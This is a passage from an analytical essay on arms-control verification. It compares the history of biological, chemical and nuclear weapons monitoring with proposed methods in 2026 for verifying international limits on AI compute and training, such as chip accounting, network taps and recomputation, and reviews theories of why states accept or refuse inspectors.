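The difference in scale matters most. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated what one aircraft could do over an unprotected city on an overcast night. A tonne of sarin would kill 400 to 800 people, and 100 kilograms of anthrax spores 420,000 to 1.4 million. That is more than 10,000 times as many deaths per kilogram. On those figures, a biological equivalent of Syria's declared chemical stock would weigh

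1,300,000 kg ÷ 10,000 = 130 kg

A state need not even store the agent. Bacteria that divide every half hour multiply about a millionfold in ten hours with enough food and air. Turning them into a usable weapon takes longer, because the state must dry and mill them and test a way to spread them. But a state that has already done that work in secret could produce a stock in weeks. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must have a much higher chance of detecting a programme that can succeed quickly.

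Chemical residues also make better evidence than biological ones. Sarin does not occur in nature, and it breaks down into compounds that have few other sources. In 1992 investigators collected soil from a Kurdish village that Iraq had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory still found sarin's breakdown products in it. Anthrax spores last even longer, but anthrax also infects livestock in many countries, so finding it near a laboratory proves little. Genetic sequencing can now tie a germ to a particular strain if investigators have a sample to compare it with.

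### Impossible or unwanted

In 1991 the parties to the biological convention asked a group of experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 measures and concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that combinations could be useful. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol. It would have required countries to declare their main biodefence and high-security laboratories, accept some randomly chosen visits, and admit investigators if other countries suspected a violation.

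On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol, which was some 200 pages long. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The United States also opposed any attempt to revise the text, and the talks collapsed.

There is good evidence for the technical objection. The Pentagon had recently bought equipment on the open market and assembled a small plant in Nevada that could grow a harmless relative of anthrax, to find out how easily another country could build one. No scheme of declarations and random visits would reliably find such a plant. Even the experts who visited Biopreparat, who knew what to look for, left without an admission. A few dozen kilograms of agent could matter militarily, so Harold Brown's double bind,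 in which any cheating large enough to matter is large enough to detect, does not hold for biological weapons.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme. After its defeat in 1991, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere, and Iraq denied ever having made biological weapons. The inspectors checked suppliers' records and found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals used only about 200 kilograms a year, and some 17 tonnes were missing. When confronted with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after a senior official defected that August, it admitted filling bombs with them. But the inspectors needed four years and powers that no undefeated state would grant.

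The United States also had motives for refusing that were unrelated to feasibility. Drug companies lobbied against visits. The Nevada plant was one of several secret biodefence projects that became public in September 2001, and some came close to what the convention forbids. Other governments also had reservations, and some cared more about easing export controls on biotechnology than about inspections.

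Routine visits would probably have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet one, with its tens of thousands of staff and its test chambers, or at least forced it to shrink, but they would probably have missed a small, careful one. Whether such a partial check is worth having is a political judgment, and in 2001 the United States decided it was not. Limits on biological weapons cannot be verified completely, but the claim that they cannot be verified at all is overstated.

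### What the treaty achieved without verification

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the veteran observer Richard Guthrie, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many feared. It is hard to separate the convention's effect from that of the weapons' own drawbacks, which had already led Nixon to give them up. But almost every state has joined, and no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. The convention also gave Washington and London a legal standard to invoke against Moscow in 1990, and the Soviet government had to pay to disguise its programme.

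The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme, the largest in history, or a smaller one that South Africa ran in the 1980s after ratifying. It also does not protect states that are falsely accused. When Russia claimed in 2022 that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, there was no inspectorate to examine the charge and dismiss it. The Security Council voted down a Russian request for an inquiry, but that did not settle the matter for people who believed the claim.

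Since the 1980s, the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not the production of weapons. Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of this power in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

### The talks in late 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus and should report to a review conference in 2027. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that the December 2025 session ended without a final report. The chair added another session in February 2026.

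On verification, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends only another working group, which would develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures" and report by the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in August 2026, and Iran and Russia have objected to the draft in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on exports of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested.

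In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman quickly supported the idea. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and not dwell on the details. Trump had given few details, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* complained. Software might help analysts compare declarations, trade records and disease reports, but, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, it cannot create a system of checks that the members have not agreed to.

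By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the working group's text, but none of it is binding unless they adopt the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days.

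## AI in 2026: what could be checked now

Like a vaccine plant, an AI data centre can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment, and nobody can tell which from outside. It holds thousands of specialised chips, known as *compute*. Developers use the chips for *training*, in which a model adjusts billions of internal numbers, its *weights*, while processing huge amounts of data. They use the same chips for *inference*, running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

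No treaty limits either activity, and AI has no equivalent of the first bomb test from which to date a lag. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, dates the start of the field to a paper published a month before OpenAI released its GPT-3 language model in 2020. Measured from GPT-3's release, the detection lag is about six years and still growing.

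### What an agreement might limit

Four kinds of limit come up most often:

- *The size of training runs.* Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would ban runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24.
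- *The use of chips.* A data centre might have permission to run existing models but not to train new ones.
- *Automated AI research.* A company might have to show that any model doing research on its behalf had passed certain tests.
- *Release without tests.* Developers might have to measure how far a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction before putting it into wide use.

The last example comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It argues that most such rules pose the same problem of identifying the models, data and code that the chips used, so that someone can test them. A state would have to prove both that its declared work is what the state says it is and that it has no undeclared work.

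Governments can already enforce some rules on their own companies, though checking a rival's companies is much harder. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### Finding the buildings

The largest data centres are hard to hide because the buildings and their power sources are visible from outside, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Analysts can put an upper limit on the number of chips at a site by estimating its electricity supply from satellite images and dividing that by the power each chip needs. A server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is roughly what 100,000 American homes use. This method does not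 show what the chips are doing.

Searching for secret data centres is possible now, but it fails for small sites. Sixteen H100 chips draw about 20 kilowatts and would fit in a back room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead. Developers are also getting better at *distributed training*, which lets many separate sites train one model.

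### Counting the chips

Chip accounting would work like this:

1. Each state declares how many AI chips it has and where they are.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.
3. Monitors follow new chips from the few factories that can make them.
4. Any large group of chips outside a monitored site counts as a violation.

Scher and colleagues set the limit in the last step at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed, 16 chips would reach the 10^22 threshold in roughly two weeks and the 10^24 threshold in roughly four years. A hundred such groups working together would reach 10^24 in roughly two weeks, using about $50 million worth of chips. This assumes that splitting the work between separate groups doesn't slow it down. Harack, Trager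 and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, deliberately assume that a cheating state would lose very little speed this way.

Inspectors must then find out what the counted chips did. In *compute accounting*, the owner lists every job and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month it has

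10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours, or 7.7 per cent of the chips' time that month. To rule out such a run, the owner must therefore account for more than 92 per cent of that time. A cheat could still spread the run over several months, using a smaller amount of unaccounted time in each.

Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Chips sold before the count began would be the weak point, much as old plutonium is in nuclear accounting.

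### Reports signed by the chip

A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. It holds a secret number, its *private key*, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature, but only a holder of the key can produce one. To locate the chip, a server sends it a question and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Servers in several places can narrow down the position. But anyone who extracts the key can send the reply from somewhere else.

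Newer chips can also sign a statement of which program they are running, while keeping the data hidden even from the machine's operator. Nvidia sells this feature, known as *confidential computing*, in its Hopper and Blackwell chips. In *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), one of the Oxford researchers describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing the data to each other.

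Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues add that a government may not trust the company that supplied the chips, which for China would often be American. They think signed reports could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but that states might have to replace older, insecure chips first.

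### Taps and a sample of the work

Another approach treats the chips as untrustworthy and watches the traffic between them. A *network tap* is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. One version of the scheme, put together from the RAND and Oxford proposals, has five steps:

1. The owner declares a job, including its code, its data and the model it starts from.
2. Taps record the traffic and compute a short fingerprint of each piece. The fingerprint changes if the data change, but reveals nothing useful about them.
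3. After the work is done, the verifier picks some pieces at random.
4. The owner takes the data for those pieces to a secure data centre that both sides oversee, where the fingerprints show whether the data are genuine.
5. Computers there run the pieces again and compare the results. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Recomputing everything would take as many chips as the original job, but a sample can be enough. If the verifier recomputes a fraction f of the work at random, and a cheat affects n independent pieces, the chance of detection is

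1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of work recomputed | Cheat affects 10 pieces | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 99 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

A verifier checking 1 per cent of the work at a 10,000-chip site would need only about 100 chips of its own. Such a check would almost certainly detect a large forbidden training run, which necessarily spans thousands of pieces of work, but would usually miss a short experiment.

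The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises a false piece every time. Chips running the same job twice can give slightly different answers, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a cheat might exploit. An owner might also declare a job that looks long but takes little time, and use the spare hours for something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fake jobs as an unsolved problem and suggest estimating total computing separately, for example with power meters. The secure data centre does not exist either, and Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

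### Limiting what a chip can do

Some checks would make forbidden work impractical without anyone having to look at the code. Training a large model across many chips requires them to constantly exchange updates to its weights, while running one sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. The groups could still run models, but training a large model across them would be impractical.

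Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and a link carries one megabyte a second. At two bytes per weight, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send, and training needs thousands of updates. The same link could carry about 250,000 words or word fragments of output a second. Engineers could compress the updates, but the link would still greatly hinder training.

Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, with monitors on site but no access to code. But it does not stop training inside a group. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about six months. Developers also increasingly improve finished models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This is mostly inference, so a slow link would hinder it less.

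A *memory wipe* erases what remains on a machine between jobs. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and asks for it back. A machine that had kept a hidden model would not have room for all the data and could not return it. The machine must be cut off from the network during the test, or it could store the data elsewhere. Amodo is developing such wipes, along with better taps and power analysis.

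### Inspectors and insiders

Baker and colleagues also include three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 insiders independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87 per cent. With 10 insiders it would be 10 per cent. In reality insiders influence one another, and a government can intimidate them all at once. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

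The nearest thing to resident inspectors in 2026 has been a voluntary arrangement between companies and outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent staff into Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Two rival governments would find this trade-off between transparency and security much harder than a company and an evaluator it had invited in.

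Even with good access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty capped the speed of research at, for example, twice the old rate, inspectors with this much uncertainty could not tell whether a company had broken it.

### What engineers have built

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment on servers with older H100 chips. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. Both projects are much smaller than a real data centre. This description comes from one of the builders and gives no results.

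| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power estimates | available | small sites |
| Inspectors counting chips | could start at once | permission to enter |
| Signed reports from chips | commercial versions on sale | attacks by powerful states |
| Taps and recomputation | pilots on single racks | no trusted data centre, little adversarial testing |
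| Slow links between groups of chips | minor changes to existing equipment | permission to enter, small training runs |
| Memory wipes | in development | machines that store data elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | could start at once | loyalty and intimidation |

Estimates of how long verification would take to develop vary with the method. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of tamper-proof processor, which sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most other methods needed years of research. In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort, or perhaps less, would make it possible. They expected only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons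 even after five years. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and Harack and colleagues also assume commitment from governments.

### How fast the target moves

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. After t months, at that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of

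2^(t/3.6)

At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3 in six months and about 100 in two years, from 27 hours to some 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. Models would therefore be very different by the time even the two-year device arrived. Over five years the factor would be about 100,000, which is too large to be a meaningful forecast.

Some researchers doubt that the benchmark reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap of that size would equal about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would put the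 most alarming forecasts further off.

Other forecasters moved the opposite way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. They based the new forecast on METR's estimate for Anthropic and its guess that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration.

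Better algorithms also weaken limits on the size of training runs, because they let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A model trained with just under 10^24 operations in 2028 would be stronger than one trained under the same limit in 2025. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restrictions on research, which monitors would have to check mainly through interviews and whistleblowers.

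### The requests of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that no company or country could afford to slow down alone. The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text and counted 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. By mid-September the number had grown to nearly 1,400, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

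Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for governments. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September urged them to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify. But Leicht and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, called the science of verification "nascent". They also reported that President Trump was not interested in pacing and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's calls for it as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing might change its mind if Chinese companies saw signs of danger in their own models.

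In late September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with another exchange due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two months later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government explained how that would work. Harack and colleagues expected verification to be hardest for military AI.

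On 24 November, researchers from the United States and China published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how the two countries might do research on them that both would trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

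### Perplexity as a yardstick

An agreement could also limit what models are able to do, regardless of how much computing went into them. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested *perplexity* as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

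Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that come next in the passage, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

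Perplexity is a simple measure, and a verifier could in principle calculate it by running a model on text that its developer had never seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

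The figures were already hard to interpret, because OpenAI's perplexity data showed a break from the earlier trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use many words of output, for example to work through a problem in stages, whereas perplexity tests one word at a time. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in ability, and a limit based on perplexity would apply equally to both.

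## How the cases compare

AI has gone about six years without working monitoring. That is twice as long as the United States took to photograph Soviet territory from orbit after the first Soviet long-range missile test, but far less than the 82 years between the first large gas attack and the first permanent chemical inspectors. In the table, working monitoring counts as starting with the first usable results, either from a rival's own instruments or from inspectors with a right to enter. A lag marked "open" had not ended by December 2026.

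| Weapon | First test or deployment | First working monitoring | Treaty in force | Detection lag | Treaty lag | Who paid for monitoring, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 1945 | none | none | 81 years, open | not started | Governments, to prepare for cuts in warheads |
| Nuclear tests in the air | 1945 | 1949 | 1963 | 4 years | 14 years | US military, to learn when Moscow had the bomb |
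| Nuclear tests underground | 1957 | about 1967 | 1990 (150-kiloton cap) | about 10 years | about 23 years | US Defense Department, to make a test ban checkable |
| Missiles in silos | 1957 | 1960 | 1972 | 3 years | 12 years | CIA and US Air Force, to find Soviet missiles |
| Several warheads on one missile | 1968 | 1994 | 1994 | 26 years | 0 | Both governments, to carry out START |
| Mobile missiles (SS-20) | 1976 | 1988 | 1988 | 12 years | 0 | Both governments, to carry out the INF Treaty |
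| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea | 1984 (nuclear Tomahawk) | none | none | 42 years, open | not started | A private American group and the Soviet Academy, to show it was possible |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | 1997 | 1997 | 82 years | 0 | Treaty members, to carry out the convention |
| Biological weapons | 1940 (Japanese attacks in China) | none | 1975, without checks | 86 years, open | not applicable | No lasting programme |
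| Advanced AI | 2020 | none | none | 6 years, open | not started | Firms, nonprofits and some governments, to prepare for possible agreements |

### How far the dates can move

In the three cases where rivals could watch from a distance, the treaty lag was two to four times as long as the detection lag. Where checking needed inspectors, the treaty lag was zero only because inspectors cannot start work until a treaty lets them in. The INF inspectors relied mostly on scales and tape measures, which were available long before 1976. Dating the ability to verify from when those tools existed would give mobile missiles a detection lag of zero and a treaty lag of 12 years.

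The lags in the row for missiles with several warheads change even more depending on the dates used. American officials were confident by 1969 that they could detect Soviet flight tests of these missiles. Using that date gives a detection lag of one year and a treaty lag of 25 years. Mayhew and colleagues date the entry into force of SALT II to 1979, which would cut the treaty lag to 10 years, but the United States never ratified that treaty.

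The new American-funded stations recorded a Soviet underground explosion as early as 1961, which would make the lags for underground tests 4 and 29 years. If the relevant treaty is the complete test ban of 1996, the treaty lag is about 59 years and has not ended. The warhead lag would be 71 years if it ended with the laboratory experiment of 2016. The lag for biological weapons would increase to 111 years if it started in 1915, when German agents infected horses and mules bound for Allied armies. The lag for AI would fall to four years if it started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

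The lags for silos and atmospheric tests are short under any reasonable choice of dates. The long lags are less certain because they include both the time engineers needed and the time governments refused entry. A New START negotiator wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that neither Washington nor Moscow had so far been willing to let foreign inspectors into sensitive warhead facilities. Part of the 81-year lag is therefore due to governments refusing access, not to a lack of instruments.

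### What the cases have in common

Spying produced the fastest results. The United States sampled the air and photographed Soviet missile sites because it wanted to know what its rival had, with or without a treaty. Vela, the only large research programme in the table that a government funded mainly to make an agreement verifiable, took about ten years, but it addressed a harder problem.

Treaties usually limited only what the parties could monitor. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal, the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, and START did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles. The exceptions include the 1963 treaty's ban on tests in space, which took effect six days before the launch of the first satellites built to detect them, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors. In both cases American officials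 thought that a country would gain little by cheating, but they were wrong about biological weapons.

Some limits were also much easier to check early. In 1967 American and Soviet sensors could have monitored a ban on testing missiles with several warheads. By 1973 the American missiles were in their silos, and there were no more tests to detect. Likewise, the United States had been making bomb material in quantity for only about two years when diplomats first discussed controlling it, and its records now have a gap equivalent to 300 bombs' worth of material. Chemical weapons are a partial counterexample, since inspectors verified the destruction of decades-old stocks, but only those that governments had declared.

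### Why better access can be dangerous

A common explanation for the scarcity of arms control is that nobody can check compliance well enough. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can simply let the other side in. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Arming wastes resources. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output. Two rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power and keep the money.
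2. Each would cheat if it could do so unseen. A deal therefore needs a minimum chance of catching a cheat, which rises with the speed and the value of secret arming.
3. A state can raise that chance as far as it likes by opening its territory. Poor sensors alone therefore cannot rule out a deal.
4. Inspectors see more than they came to see. A visit to check for banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Access therefore has a maximum, beyond which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the deal.
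5. A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Without the fourth premise, a deal would always be possible, even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. This is because inspectors would detect cheating at once, leaving the cheated side no worse off than if it had never signed.

The maximum comes from a second inequality, which sits beside the one that sets the minimum. As before, k is the cost of cheating, λ the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and δ the discount on future payoffs. W is what the watcher expects from a war or an arms race after seeing inside the other state. N is what the builder can expect once it has the new weapon, and V is what it can expect if the attempt fails and the deal is over. The deal can hold when

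1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value of lasting peace, at one unit per period. The left side adds up what the two states could get by leaving the deal, the watcher by exploiting its knowledge and the builder by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the gains will keep both states in it. In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so peace is worth 10 in total, k is 0.2, λ is 0.1, N is 9.5 and V is 3. The watcher expects W = 5 before any inspection. If access good enough to deter cheating raises W to 6, the left side is about 9.5 and the deal holds, but if it raises W to 7, the left side is about 10.4 and the deal fails.

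The model predicts that states will reach agreements without inspectors where their own sensors can provide the minimum verification needed. Where sensors fall short but giving inspectors access is fairly harmless, it predicts agreements with inspectors. Otherwise, it predicts no agreement.

### Iraq, Britain and the INF talks

Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three arms races. In the first, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost every obstructed visit involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discussed whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior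 American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weakness. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers worried that inspection would show France the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the navy put it. The Allies had already supervised Germany's land and air forces intrusively, and by French and British accounts this had worked. So the obstacle to limits on those forces was concern about what inspectors would see, not a lack of verification methods.

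In the Cold War, the first round of INF talks failed when the United States wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The talks succeeded in the second round, once the United States had narrowed that demand and designed the limited X-ray later used at Votkinsk.

Together the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much fear of inspectors added to the spending. The evidence has other limits. Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so American suspicion had some basis. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites explain why the missile freeze of 1964 failed and the agreement of 1972 succeeded, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers and no longer had to accept inferiority. The Soviet government reassessed the danger of inspectors only after Gorbachev took power.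 The theory depends on how dangerous leaders believe access to be, so it explains past decisions better than it predicts future ones.

### Governments that do not want a deal

Some governments negotiate to gain an edge. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes talks that aim at disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all three aims in Nixon's handling of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by treaty instead of by racing. That is sound, but the rival must also accept inferiority, which neither Washington nor Moscow would do when they exchanged proposals on missiles with several warheads in 1970.

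A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expresses doubt that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and says Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, even perfect monitoring would achieve little. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must be open to a bargain before the means of enforcing it matter.

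Coe's co-author, Vaynman, has since given politics a larger part. *Enemies in Agreement* proposes that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are in upheaval. A state that was sure its enemy would cheat becomes less sure and risks a deal, but only with strong monitoring. States that had trusted each other informally become warier and write down modest commitments. Neither kind of state needs to believe that the new leader is a reformer. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and the Republicans' losses in that year's elections. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The theory fits the timing of the first INF inspections better than any change in equipment does. It fits the 1972 agreements less well, because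 neither country's leadership was in that kind of upheaval.

### New sensors can help or harm

If access is the difficulty, a better sensor helps only when it reveals compliance and little else. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, suggests asking how much any new technology improves what a state can see by itself, whether the parties can show that they control the information it collects, and whether it makes hiding easier.

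Satellites made verification easier in the 1960s because they could find silos without anyone's permission. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk gave the inspected side some control, because Soviet staff could check where the beam had fallen and have a bad image erased. New technology can also make verification harder. Vaynman's examples include small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing. If a printer could make missile parts in any workshop, inspectors would have fewer factory gates to watch.

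Better analysis can also make a state more reluctant to share data. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the inspected side must consider what future software might extract from records it hands over today. It therefore shares less, which leaves the other side less certain and asking for more. Daley makes this point about AI agreements and has no completed case to test it on, but the British and Iraqi refusals came from the same worry about what visitors might work out.

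### Verified agreements since the 1970s

The number of agreements has grown since 1945, and Coe and Vaynman conjecture that satellites and electronic eavesdropping explain part of the growth. Data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University allow a rough check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by how strict their oversight is. In the strictest group, an independent body can confirm what states report. In the next group, states only report on themselves, and the third group provides only for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight.

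Governments made 17 new agreements of the strictest kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has since expired. Sensors improved greatly over the same decades, and by 2021 independent researchers could find 320 new Chinese silos in commercial satellite images. A decline in monitoring ability therefore does not explain the drop in verified agreements.

The count needs some care, because Tefera, Kumar and colleagues produced it at a two-day research event and included the SALT agreements, which had no inspectors, among the inspection regimes. Some of the fall after the 1990s may also reflect earlier success, since the world did not need a second chemical weapons convention. The 2002 warhead treaty had no verification provisions, so it does not support another possible explanation, that better sensors replaced inspectors and states made less intrusive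 agreements instead.

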